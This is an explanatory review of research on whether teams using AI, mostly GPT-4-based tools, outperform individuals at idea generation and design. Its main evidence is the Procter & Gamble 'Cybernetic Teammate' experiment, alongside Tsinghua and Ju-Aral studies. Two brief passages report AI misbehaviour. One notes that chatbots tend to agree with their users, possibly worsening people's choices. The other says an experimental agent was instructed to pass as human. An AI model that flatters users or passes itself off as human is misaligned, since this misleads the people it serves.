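# Do Teams Using AI Outperform Individuals at Design and Knowledge Exploration?

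## What is compared and how exploration is measured

Research on teamwork and artificial intelligence (AI) asks whether people find designs, product ideas and new knowledge faster with an AI system than without one, whether what they find is better, and whether they should search together or alone. The AI in most of the experiments is a large language model, a program like ChatGPT that has learned from vast amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. Results vary considerably between experiments, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers compared. A team with AI can do better than a person without AI but no better than one person with AI. It can also do better than one person with AI but worse than the same team members working separately, or than the AI working alone.

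### Five ways of working

An unaided individual does the task alone, without AI. An unaided team is two or more people who do it together without AI. An individual with AI is one person working with an AI system. Researchers usually call this a human-AI pair when they compare it with a pair of people. A team with AI is two or more people working together with an AI system. When AI works alone, a person writes the assignment, and then either one AI system does the work or several AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one) share it as an AI-only team.

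The published literature uses labels such as "human-AI team" loosely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers on "human-AI teams" into five quite different kinds of team, based on how the members depended on each other, who led and how they communicated. One experiment they cite has a person and an AI check faces at the entrance to a restricted building, and another has two people and an AI take reconnaissance photographs from the air. They doubt that findings carry over from one kind of team to another.

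To separate what a teammate contributes from what AI contributes, researchers cross the two in a two-by-two experiment.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Unaided individual (U) | Individual with AI (A) |
| Two or more people together | Unaided team (T) | Team with AI (B) |

Let U and T be the average scores of individuals and teams without AI, and A and B their average scores with it. Then T − U is the benefit of a teammate without AI, and A − U is the benefit of AI to one person. The more interesting number is the interaction, (B − A) − (T − U), which measures how much AI changes the benefit of a teammate. If a teammate adds two points without AI and only half a point with it, the interaction is −1.5, and AI has replaced most of the teammate's contribution. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with this four-group design at the consumer-goods company Procter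 & Gamble.

Participants are randomly assigned to the four cells. If they chose for themselves, those who chose AI might also be keener or more skilled, and nobody could tell whether the tool or the person produced the better result. Random assignment spreads such traits roughly evenly across the cells, so a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the way of working.

The table has no cell for AI alone, so a two-by-two experiment cannot detect human-AI synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. This design also lacks a comparison that psychologists have insisted on since the 1950s.

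### Nominal groups and process loss

Two people working together for a day use twice as much labour as one unaided person, so a fairer comparison for the team is a nominal group: the same number of people, who work separately and whose results the researchers pool afterwards. The idea comes from research on brainstorming. Alex Osborn, who popularized the method, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block tested this by having some people brainstorm for 12 minutes in groups of four and others alone. They then combined the lists of four solo workers, counting any repeated idea once. These nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones.

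*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 and equally well in the other four. The gap between what a team produces and what its members could produce separately is called process loss, and the paper examined three possible causes. Members might do less because nobody can tell who contributed what (free riding), hold back for fear of what the others think (evaluation apprehension), or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking).

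In their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe studied blocking. Sixty psychology students at the University of Tübingen spent 15 minutes, in groups of four, thinking of ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Real groups came up with 56 different ideas on average and nominal groups with 106. Other students sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when someone in their group was talking. Those who had to wait until every light was off produced 38 ideas if they could hear the others over earphones and 46 if they could not. Those who saw the same lights but could ignore them produced 103. Three groups per condition is very few, but the gap between waiting and not waiting is far larger than any other difference in the data. It is less clear why waiting reduces the number of ideas so much. Hearing other people made no significant difference, so distraction probably isn't the reason.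 They suggested that people in a group feel less obliged to fill the time.

An individual with AI never waits for a colleague to stop talking, so given these results one would expect that person to do well against a team for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the AI's ideas. Process loss also depends on group size. All four ties in Diehl and Stroebe's count came from groups of two. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991), which statistically pooled earlier research, found bigger losses in bigger groups and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them down, so an experiment on pairs is weak evidence about a team of eight.

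### Searching a design space

Researchers treat the possible answers to a problem as a space so they can describe how far apart ideas are, which a count of ideas does not show. A design space is the set of all designs someone could build for a given problem. A knowledge space is the set of topics, ideas and combinations of ideas that researchers could study. Exploration means searching parts of the space far from the starting point or from what others have tried.

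Distance matters because design choices interact. In an invented example, a designer chooses the metal and the tube width for a bicycle frame. Steel with thin tubes scores 6 out of 10. Steel with wide tubes is heavy and scores 4, aluminium with thin tubes bends and scores 3, and aluminium with wide tubes is light and stiff and scores 8. A designer who starts with thin steel tubes and changes one thing at a time stops at 6, because either change alone makes the frame worse. Reaching 8 requires changing both at once.

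Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) brought this picture into the study of organizations. Each combination of choices is a place on a map, and its performance is the height of the ground there. When choices interact, the ground is rugged, with many separate peaks, and an organization that improves by small steps climbs whichever peak is near its starting point. If that peak is a low one, more small steps from the top gain nothing, but a few attempts in distant places may land on the slope of a higher one.

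How much this matters depends on the problem, as Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007), in *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, worked out by simulation. Their firms make 12 yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. The score of a combination *d* is the average contribution of its *N* decisions,

$$P(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i ,$$

where *C<sub>i</sub>* is a random number between 0 and 1, and the computer draws a new one for each setting of decision *i* and of the decisions that influence it. With no interactions, a firm could settle each decision by itself and would always reach the top. Rivkin and Siggelkow held the number of interactions fixed and rearranged them. Where a few decisions influenced all the rest, the landscape had 3.4 peaks on average, and 56% of the firms that changed one decision at a time reached the highest. Where a few decisions depended on nearly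 all the others, it had 129 peaks, and 3% of firms got there. Firms that could also change two decisions at once ended up ahead by about 2% of the best possible score on the smoother landscape and 7% on the rugged one. They paid nothing for the extra searching, which real designers do.

Another drawback of exploration is that most distant attempts are bad, since most places on the map are lower than a hill someone has already climbed, so the searcher has to be able to discard the failures. People may also explore too much. In a laboratory experiment in *Search on Rugged Landscapes* (Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher, 2014), participants searched such a landscape. They stayed close to what had worked after a success and moved further away after a failure, but overall they explored too much and gave up on small improvements that were still available.

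### Four things that decide the best idea

A company that wants one new product can afford many bad ideas. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, start from this point: most organizations would prefer one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones to 100 merely good ones. If each idea is a random draw from a pool of possible ideas, the quality of the best one depends on the average quality of the pool, the spread of quality within it, and the number of draws. Let *F*(*z*) be the chance that a single idea scores *z* or less. The chance that all *n* ideas score *z* or less is *F*(*z*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the expected score of the best is

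$$E[M_n] = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - F(z)^n\right)dz .$$

Since *F*(*z*) never exceeds 1, raising it to a higher power can only shrink it, so more ideas can only help. The fourth factor is the group's skill at choosing, because a good idea has no value if the group doesn't choose it.

Suppose two groups have five ideas each. The first group's ideas score 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7, an average of 6.4. The second group's score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, an average of 4.6. The second group has the best idea despite its lower average. But if it misjudges its ideas and develops the one that scored 5, it ends up with a worse idea than any the first group could have picked.

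The same trade-off holds for larger numbers. The standard deviation (SD) measures spread as the typical distance of scores from their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie within one SD of the average. Ten ideas from a pool with an average of 6 and an SD of 1 have an expected best of about 7.5. Ten from a worse but more varied pool, with an average of 5 and an SD of 2, have an expected best of about 8.1. A group drawing from the first pool could catch up by producing 30 ideas.

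Girotra and colleagues tested the theory on 44 students from a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had AI. In groups of four, the students spent 30 minutes inventing sports or dormitory products. Sometimes they worked as a team throughout, and sometimes each worked alone for the first ten minutes before joining the others. Groups produced about 28 ideas when members started alone, compared with 12 when they worked together throughout. A panel of 41 business students rated the commercial value of every idea from 1 to 10, and the top five ideas averaged 6.0 when members started alone and 5.2 when they did not. The groups were poor at choosing among their ideas, and the correlation between their rankings and the panel's was below 0.2 under both arrangements. Among the ideas the groups selected, starting alone no longer had an advantage in commercial value, but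 it still had one on a second measure, how likely students were to buy the product.

The best-draw calculation also gives a standard for judging teams. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the better of two people working separately scores on average 0.56 SD above the typical individual. A pair that beats the typical individual by less than that may have done worse than its two members would have done apart, provided that someone could have told which of their two results was better. The students chose badly, so this condition may not hold.

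### Speed, quality, novelty and diversity

Researchers measure speed as either the time people need to finish or the amount they finish in a fixed time. The result can also depend on whether they count elapsed time or total labour. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1952 experiment with the game Twenty Questions, in which groups solved problems sooner but individuals used fewer minutes of labour per solution. When everyone works to the same deadline, a gain in speed can show up only as more or longer output, and may not show up at all.

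To measure quality, most researchers ask experts or potential customers to rate each result without telling them who made it or whether AI helped. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, each proposal received more than three such ratings on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. To compare experiments with different scales, researchers convert a difference into standard deviations (SDs) of the comparison group. If unaided individuals average 5.0 with an SD of 1.5, and individuals with AI average 5.6, the effect is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with AI would outscore about 66 of every 100 people without it. The same 0.6 points would be 0.2 SD in a more varied comparison group with an SD of 3. Raters who disagree a lot also increase the SD, which makes a real gain look smaller.

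Novelty is the originality of a single result. Raters can judge it directly, or researchers can count how many other people had the same idea. Collective diversity is how much the results of many people or teams differ from one another, so it can only be measured across the whole set. If a hundred people ask the same AI for a toy idea and ninety get the same clever one, a rater who sees each proposal separately may rate every one as novel. The proposals have still become more alike, which researchers call homogenization. Measuring homogenization requires a definition of similarity. Girotra and colleagues had judges sort each sports product idea by product type, sport and main benefit, then counted how many of the three it shared with the idea before it. For engineering designs, researchers often calculate a distance between each pair. They measure breadth of search in science in much the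 same way, using the topics that papers combine instead of product features.

AI might raise the average quality of ideas but, by making them more alike, lower the chance that any of them is exceptional.

### The jagged frontier

Whether AI helps depends on the task, and it is hard to see which tasks it helps with. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Their experiment, first published as a working paper in September 2023, randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts for it. On 18 tasks around inventing and launching a product, consultants with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and earned higher marks for quality. The remaining task, a case on brand strategy, looked no harder, but the answer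 depended on remarks in interview notes that GPT-4 overlooked. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those with GPT-4 and the introduction.

The frontier is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. It also moves. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a task it failed may be easy for a current model. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still calls AI capabilities jagged, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues on economic grounds that a system that is very good on average can be hard to use productively when people cannot tell where its errors lie. An experiment with one model on one task therefore tests one point near the frontier at one time, so any report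 of its result should include the date and model.

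## The view that teams with AI do best

Supporters of this view hold that AI adds to what colleagues give each other and does not replace it. AI can offer ideas and facts from outside each member's field within seconds. Colleagues know the company and its customers, and they can tell each other when an idea is bad. A team with AI should therefore do better than both a team without AI and one person with AI. The advantage over one person with AI is harder to support, because AI could help everyone and still leave a second person with little to add.

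The main evidence is the Procter & Gamble (P&G) experiment in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which ran from May to July 2024 and was published in *Organization Science* in June 2026. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, wrote in a blog post of the same title that teams with AI did best overall. He thought their success with the very best proposals suggested that human teams have value beyond what AI gives one person. P&G concluded in *The Future of Collaboration* (2025) that "the best results come from working with AI, not replacing human interaction". François Candelon, a fellow of the Harvard institute that led the experiment, went further in an October 2025 *Fortune* column, also of that title. He put teams with AI "in an entirely different league" from both unaided teams and individuals with AI, a much stronger claim than the experiment's results support.

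### How the experiment worked

P&G starts most new products in small teams that pair someone from research and development (R&D) with someone from the commercial side. Senior managers told researchers that these pairs struggled to find time to meet and that the two departments had different cultures. Eleven researchers, led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, set up one-day online workshops that copied this early stage of product development. Of the 826 employees who took part, the analysis covers the 791 whom the researchers assigned at random. The other 35 arrived too late or were too senior. Participants had worked at P&G for 10 to 12 years on average.

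Some participants worked alone and others in pairs of one R&D and one commercial employee, with or without AI. This made four groups, with 550 individuals and teams in total. The members of a pair talked over Microsoft Teams, and one of them shared a screen and submitted the proposal. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit, such as how to persuade consumers who had never tried a certain type of product to make it part of their routine. The best proposals in each group went to the heads of the business units.

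The individuals and teams with AI used a tool built on GPT-4, or GPT-4o at the July workshop. They first received an hour of training in writing prompts and a set of ready-made ones. Only 38% used the ready-made prompts, and the rest scored just as well. The researchers told participants that each would get a personalized version of the workshop, but not that others were working under different conditions.

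Raters then scored every proposal without knowing who had written it. The 2026 article calls them experts, but the April 2025 working paper of *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes them as 22 business and engineering students or recent graduates from top schools. They made 1,595 evaluations, or 2.9 per proposal, slightly fewer than the "more than three" in the article. The scores that two raters gave the same proposal had a correlation of only 0.20, although a second measure of agreement was 0.45, within the range that earlier research found among reviewers of grant applications. Since the raters were blind, their disagreement should not favour any of the four groups, but it does make real differences harder to detect.

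### Average quality

The table gives quality in SDs above the average unaided individual. The numbers of top-tenth proposals follow from the published percentages.

| | Individuals or teams | Average quality | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided individual | 154 | 0 | 5.8% (9) |
| Unaided team | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% (11) |
| Individual with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% (12) |
| Team with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% (19) |

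Teams with AI have the highest average score, and their gain over unaided individuals is about 10% when measured in the raters' points. All three gains over unaided individuals are larger than chance would readily explain.

For this view to hold, teams with AI must also beat the other two groups, and the evidence for that is thin. The researchers found no significant difference in average quality between teams with AI and individuals with AI. A teammate added 0.24 SD without AI but only 0.02 SD with it, an interaction of about −0.23. They interpret a little over half of AI's benefit to an individual as AI substituting for a teammate.

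AI seemed to help teams by 0.15 SD, but the p-value was 0.24. If AI had no effect on teams, a difference at least this large would still turn up in about one experiment in four. The p-value implies that the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.10 and +0.39 SD, a range that includes both no benefit and a benefit as large as the one AI gave to individuals. The result is therefore unclear, rather than evidence that AI does nothing for teams.

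Part of the reason is that the experiment had far fewer teams than planned. *Generative AI & TeamWork* (Ayoubi, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani, 2024), the plan registered on 13 May 2024, the day the workshops began, called for 182 pairs with AI, 182 pairs without, 94 individuals with AI and 30 without. When one member of a pair did not turn up, the researchers moved the other to the matching solo group. This left 241 pairs instead of 364, and 309 people working alone instead of 124.

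The reassignment probably did little harm to the comparison between people with and without AI, whose backgrounds also match most closely. It makes the comparison between individuals and teams somewhat less reliable. Around 60% of the people who worked alone came from R&D, compared with half of those in teams, and the people who worked alone had been at the company a year or two longer. When the researchers adjusted for seniority, experience, gender and earlier use of AI, the gain for teams with AI rose to 0.46 SD, while the gain for individuals with AI stayed at 0.37 SD. The difference of 0.09 SD between these gains is still smaller than the margin of error on either one.

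### "Three times more likely"

The most repeated result is about the best proposals. Candelon wrote that teams with AI were "three times more likely" to produce a solution in the top 10%, but did not name the comparison group. The research review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) repeats the figure, also without naming the comparison group.

Of the proposals from teams with AI, 15.0% ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% of those from unaided individuals. The first share is 2.6 times the second, which the researchers round to "roughly three times". The share for teams with AI was about 1.6 times that of unaided teams (p = 0.19) and just under twice that of individuals with AI (p = 0.06). Neither of these two differences meets the usual significance threshold of 0.05, though the second is close.

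Only 51 proposals in the experiment reached the top tenth. If teams with AI had reached it at the same rate as unaided teams, they would have had 12 proposals there instead of 19, so the claim that AI helps teams to exceptional results depends on seven proposals. Disagreement among raters matters more here than it does for averages, because one rater's score can move a proposal into or out of the top tenth. Judging by the two published measures of agreement, the average scores of a second panel of three raters would correlate with those of the first at between 0.4 and 0.7, so a different panel would have picked a noticeably different top tenth.

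Ayoubi and colleagues also did not register the share of top-tenth proposals as an outcome. Their primary outcomes were the proposals and their evaluations. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, they write that their interest in exceptional results emerged along the way and that P&G cared most about top-quality solutions. It is fine to look at a result nobody planned to test, but researchers who look at several outcomes after the fact will sometimes find a striking one by luck, so this finding needs a second experiment designed to test it.

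Some of the numbers in the *Fortune* column are wrong. Candelon reports that individuals with AI improved by "nearly 40%", apparently reading the 0.37 SD gain as a percentage. The researchers put the improvement at 9.6%. The column makes the same conversion with participants' ratings of their enthusiasm, energy and excitement before and after the task. Compared with unaided individuals, these positive feelings rose by 0.46 SD more among individuals with AI, 0.64 SD more among teams with AI and 0.27 SD more among unaided teams. Candelon gives the first two figures as 46% and 64%. The ordering does support the view that people enjoy working in a team with AI most, but participants were rating a single day's work with a tool that was new to many of them.

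A company could still reasonably take the top-tenth result seriously. The researchers estimate that a workshop for about 800 professionals costs more than a million dollars, and that even a small rise in the chance of a hit product could bring in hundreds of millions. A company does not need a p-value below 0.05 to act on its best guess, and the best guess from this experiment is that teams with AI produce more exceptional proposals. But teams also use twice as many people as individuals, and the experiment did not compare them with two people working separately with AI.

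### Better ideas and worse choices

The workshop had three stages, so the researchers could see which stages AI helped with. Each individual or team wrote down five ideas, chose one, and developed it into a full proposal.

The researchers fixed the number of ideas at five to separate quantity from quality. But producing many ideas is one of the things a language model does most easily. One of the ready-made prompts told the model to list 20 ideas and then make them bolder and more different from each other. The limit of five probably hides part of AI's benefit for both individuals and teams.

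Even so, the five ideas were better on average when people had AI. The gap between the best and worst of the five stayed about the same, so AI seems to have raised the whole set. By the best-draw calculation, a higher average with the same spread also means a better best idea.

Unaided teams, however, were better at choosing among their ideas. They picked the idea that raters scored highest about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and teams with AI and 20% for random picking. With 115 unaided teams and 281 individuals and teams with AI, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in fifty experiments. People with AI still ended up with better ideas than people without it, because the ideas they chose from were better.

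The researchers suggest several reasons for the poorer choices. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which may make people more attached to their first ideas, whereas a colleague is likely to object. People may also understand an idea less well if they did not work it out themselves. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and some participants may never have asked the AI to help them choose.

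This result is a problem for the view that teams with AI do best. It is the clearest sign in the experiment that human colleagues contribute something AI does not, yet teams with AI lost that advantage. A team might fix this by using AI to generate ideas and then choosing among them without it. No group in the experiment worked that way, so it is still unknown whether a team could keep both advantages.

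People with AI were also worse at judging their finished work. Right after submitting their proposals, participants said whether they expected to place in the top 10%. Those with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect it than unaided individuals, although their proposals were better on average. A company that let teams put forward only the proposals they felt sure of could lose some of AI's benefit.

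### What AI did for specialists

P&G pairs R&D with commercial staff because each group tends to focus on its own half of the problem. When the raters scored how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7, R&D staff working alone without AI leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards market-oriented ones. This difference disappeared among individuals with AI.

The researchers write that unaided teams also produced balanced proposals, but in their data those proposals clustered around two points, one technical and one commercial. They take this as a sign that the more influential member often got their way. Proposals from teams with AI formed a single cluster in the middle. The bimodality coefficient, a measure of whether scores form two clusters, was 0.564 for unaided teams and 0.482 for teams with AI. An even spread of scores gives about 0.556, so unaided teams were barely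 above that value, and the researchers describe the shift as moderate.

If this balance is real, AI may have made pairs work more like the cross-functional teams that P&G wants. The case that it improved the proposals is weaker. Technical and commercial proposals received similar quality scores, so balancing the two would not by itself have raised a team's score.

Experience with product development made more difference to unaided teams than to individuals with AI. The researchers counted participants as experienced if new products were a core part of their job rather than occasional work, and counted a team as experienced if at least one member was. Unaided teams beat unaided individuals by 0.31 SD if the team was experienced, but by only 0.02 SD if it was not. Individuals with AI gained 0.43 SD if experienced and 0.32 SD if not.

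Among individuals working without AI, those without the experience scored 0.01 SD below the group's average, and those with it scored 0.01 SD above. These figures do not support the researchers' statement that inexperienced people performed relatively poorly alone without AI, or the idea that AI rescued weaker employees. Inexperienced people did not benefit from a partner who was equally new to the work, but AI helped them about as much as an experienced partner would have.

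Among people with AI, having a teammate made no visible difference for either the inexperienced or the experienced. Inexperienced teams gained 0.33 SD and inexperienced individuals 0.32 SD, while experienced teams gained 0.40 SD and experienced individuals 0.43 SD. These subgroups are small, with margins of error of about 0.15 to 0.2 SD, so a moderate benefit from a teammate could have gone undetected in either one.

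### Time, length and polish

The 2026 article does not report how long people took, but the 2025 working paper of *The Cybernetic Teammate* does. According to its text, compared with unaided individuals, individuals with AI spent 16.4% less time and teams with AI spent 12.7% less. Unaided teams took about as long as unaided individuals. P&G's statement that teams with AI were about 12% faster comes from the same comparison.

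In the working paper's analysis of the logarithm of time, the savings are much larger, equivalent to about 31% for individuals with AI and 27% for teams with AI. The difference is probably because logarithms reduce the influence of the few people who took extremely long. Converted back into minutes, the typical times were 25.5 for unaided individuals, 26.5 for unaided teams, 17.7 for individuals with AI and 18.6 for teams with AI. These times cover only the measured task, which was part of a day-long workshop.

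Counting both members' time, an unaided team used 53 minutes of labour and a team with AI used 37, compared with under 18 for one person with AI. Teams with AI were faster than unaided teams, but they used about twice as much labour as individuals with AI to reach an average quality 0.02 SD higher.

People with AI also wrote far more. Unaided individuals wrote 381 words on average and unaided teams only about 30 more, while individuals with AI wrote 886 and teams with AI 925. Much of that text came straight from the model, judging by the share of sentences at least 90% similar to something the AI had written. AI text made up more than three-quarters of many participants' proposals, while a smaller number of participants kept none and seem to have used AI only to brainstorm or check ideas. People who copied heavily still put in effort. Those who kept at least some AI text had sent the model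 18.7 prompts on average, and those whose proposals consisted entirely of AI text had sent 23.9.

Raters may therefore have rewarded long, fluent prose even though the ideas were no better. The researchers give three reasons to doubt this. Among participants without AI, longer proposals did not score higher. Adjusting for typing errors barely changed the results. The advantage had already appeared in the first five ideas, before anyone had written a full proposal.

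The last of these is the most convincing, although AI may also have partly worded the first ideas of the people who used it. The point about length is weaker than it looks, because proposals by people without AI averaged around 400 words and so provide little evidence of how raters react to 900-word proposals. The results were similar when the researchers had an AI system score the proposals, but an AI rater may well also favor AI prose.

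Raters also scored proposals from people with AI higher on novelty, impact and business potential, but not on feasibility. If good writing were lifting every score, feasibility should have risen too. So the gain probably comes at least partly from better ideas, though these would still have to prove practical to manufacture. Proposals by people with AI also resembled each other more.

### Limits and funding

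The researchers acknowledge that the setting was narrow. They studied one consumer-goods company, at the earliest stage of product development, for one day. Partners worked together remotely, and most did not know each other. Established teams have shared habits and know who is good at what, and it is unclear whether AI would help them more or less. Larger teams, or teams whose members all have the same expertise, might also behave differently.

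Mollick suggests that the results may be a lower bound, since the participants had little experience with prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were weaker than later models, and chatbots are not built for groups. This is a fair point about how much AI helps, but not about how much better a team with AI is than one person with AI. A stronger model could make a colleague more useful by leaving the pair more time to judge its suggestions, or less useful by covering still more of what the colleague knows. Software designed for groups would presumably favour teams. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

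P&G gave money to Harvard Business School's AI institute between 2023 and 2025, and Karim Lakhani, one of the senior authors, was a paid consultant for the company in 2021 and 2022. Four of the eleven authors are P&G employees, who arranged access to the company and its staff. The authors state that they kept full intellectual independence, and Mollick adds that P&G had no control over the results or data. Random assignment and blind raters make it hard for a sponsor to influence the scores. These ties could more easily affect which results get the most attention, and the result that got the most was not preregistered and concerned the subject P&G cared most about.

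### A second experiment, with larger teams

An experiment at Tsinghua University gives the view some independent support. In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) studied 435 professionals and students in a laboratory, in 122 teams of three to five. They randomly assigned the teams to work without AI, with one GPT-4 chatbot for the whole team, or with one for each member. The teams wrote a digital strategy for a traditional retail chain and a series of articles on job hunting for students. Six online raters, who did not know which teams had AI, scored each piece of work from 1 to 10.

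Unaided teams averaged 5.59 for overall quality, compared with 5.99 for teams with one chatbot and 5.97 for teams with several. After adjusting for team characteristics such as size, age and measured intelligence, Li and colleagues estimated the benefit of AI at 0.42 points (p < 0.01). Novelty also rose, but the increase in usefulness was only marginally significant. Teams with AI did not finish significantly sooner.

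Li and colleagues call the effect small because AI accounted for only 3.7% of the variation in quality between pieces of work. With two-thirds of the teams using AI, that share is equivalent to a gain of roughly 0.4 SD, about as much as AI gave individuals at P&G and more than double the 0.15 SD it gave P&G's teams. The studies used different tasks and raters, so their results are only loosely comparable. Together, though, they make it more likely that AI does help teams and that the P&G experiment had too few pairs to show it clearly.

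The Tsinghua evidence is weaker on whether a team with AI beats one person with AI. Li and colleagues later recruited another 139 people to do the same two tasks alone with GPT-4. These individuals finished much faster than the teams but scored lower than the teams with AI and the unaided teams. When the analysis accounted for time spent, they matched the unaided teams but still scored lower than the teams with AI.

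Since the researchers did not randomly assign people to work alone or in a team, the gap may partly reflect who signed up for the later experiment. Adjusting for time spent on the task does not solve this, because working in a team affects how long people work. People who stayed longer may also have been more conscientious. The teams also had three to five people doing work that one person did alone, so it is less surprising that they did better.

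## The view that one person with AI can replace a team

At P&G, one person with GPT-4 did about as well as two people without it, and finished sooner. A company that reads this result might give each employee an AI system and put half as many people on each project.

The argument for replacing a team with one person is that AI supplies most of what a second person would. A colleague from another department fills gaps in what someone knows, and GPT-4 did this well enough that R&D and commercial staff working alone with it wrote equally balanced proposals. A colleague can also make the work more pleasant. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, anxiety, frustration and distress fell by 0.23 SD more among individuals with AI than among unaided individuals, and unaided teams showed no such fall. AI is also available whenever its user is, so nobody has to schedule a meeting.

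Finding that one person with AI can match a team without it doesn't show whether a second person still adds anything once the first has AI. A company whose teams already use AI needs to know that.

### Swapping the colleague for an AI agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) tested what happens when AI replaces a human teammate. In October 2024, they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to work with another participant or with an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The analysis covers 2,234 people, 1,258 with an AI partner and 976 with a human one.

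Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. They worked on a shared web page with a chat window. Each ad needed a headline, a main text, a short description and an image, either one of seven stock pictures or a new one made with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. The agent received everything on the screen, and every ten seconds the software prompted it to send a message, edit the text, pick or generate an image, or wait. It could do everything a person could except submit an ad. Pairs of people could also use the image generator, so they lacked AI help only with writing and discussion.

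Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and they instructed the AI agent to pass as human. Afterwards, 94.5% of the people with an AI partner correctly identified it as an AI.

Participants with an AI partner submitted 5.8 ads each, while pairs of people submitted 7.6 between them, or 3.8 each. The main figure of 50% more ads per worker is therefore right, but a human-AI pair made about a quarter fewer ads than a pair of people. Two people, each with an AI partner, would have made between 11 and 12. People with an AI partner also left the headline and text blank less often, so the extra ads were not half-finished.

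A separate group of 1,168 Americans then rated every ad from 1 to 7, with about four ratings per ad. Text from human-AI pairs scored 0.32 points higher than text from human pairs, and their images scored 0.14 points lower. Raters were equally likely to say they would click on either group's ads. The ads from human-AI pairs also resembled each other more. Both groups generated similar numbers of images, so the human pairs' advantage in images probably came from choosing among them. Ju and Aral suggest that two people can argue about a picture until both like it, whereas GPT-4o was poor at judging which picture would appeal.

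The researchers also ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in January and February 2025. Each of 400 campaigns tested five ads against each other in its own set of ZIP codes. X users saw the ads about 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two kinds of ad performed alike. The click rate for ads from human-AI pairs was about 1% lower, with a margin of error of roughly 5%, and a click cost 12 cents more on an average of $7.53, with a margin of about 42 cents. These margins make a large difference in either direction unlikely. But the field test used only one or two ads from each participant, so making more ads brought no advantage. The number of ads would also matter to an advertiser who can test them all and keep the best.

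According to the abstract, better text raised click rates and better images lowered the cost per click. The text result is real but small. Each extra point of rated text quality was associated with a click rate about 3.5% higher, but AI raised text quality by only a third of a point, which implies about 1% more clicks. The image result did not reach the usual significance threshold, as stated in the body of the paper.

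### The missing solo worker

Nobody in this experiment worked alone without AI. If an unaided individual would have submitted six ads in 40 minutes, then the AI partner added nothing, and the whole gain per worker came from process loss in the human pairs. This is plausible because the task made people wait for each other. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission, and they had only one ad on the screen at a time. Diehl and Stroebe found that this sort of waiting roughly halved the number of ideas a group produced.

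Ju and Aral acknowledge the gap and call AI a partial substitute for a second person. Results from other experiments suggest that their AI partner did help. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments), found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 SD on average across 1,955 comparisons. But the benefit varied so much between comparisons that the average is a poor guide to any one task. Such a benefit also does not show that AI has replaced anybody. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that a worker may finish sooner or do better with AI without AI taking over anyone else's task.

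Ju and Aral's analysis probably favoured the human pairs by leaving out 83 sessions, 14% of the human pairs, in which one partner quit or ran out of time. That makes sense for studying collaboration, but a manager would count those sessions as failures, and an AI partner does not drop out. But the human pairs were strangers with no special knowledge of advertising, and a partner who adds no new knowledge is easier to replace than one of P&G's product specialists.

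### More messages, fewer edits

Having an AI partner also changed how people worked, and random assignment makes these differences as credible as the differences in output. Compared with people in human pairs, those with an AI partner sent 56% more messages, and the share of their messages that dealt with the task was 24% higher. They made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. They left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with an average of 50% in human pairs, which is true by construction. One participant told the agent to generate an image of a professional at a desk, and it did. Members of human pairs apologized for coffee breaks and debated whether blue or green would look better.

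Some of this may come from how Ju and Aral set up the agent. They instructed it to ask questions, consult its partner before doing anything and prioritize keeping that partner engaged over acting. An agent with those instructions would draw out more messages about the task regardless of what people thought of AI. Ju and Aral also used prompts to give the agents different personalities. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) reports that the match between agent and person matters, so an average over all the human-AI pairs may understate what a well-matched pair can do.

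It is much less certain that these habits caused the better results. According to the abstract, two mechanisms, talk about the task and delegation, "explained these effects". But Ju and Aral did not assign anyone to talk more about the task or to delegate more, and they describe this part of the analysis as *post hoc* and correlational. People who are comfortable with AI may give it clearer instructions and also write better ads for other reasons.

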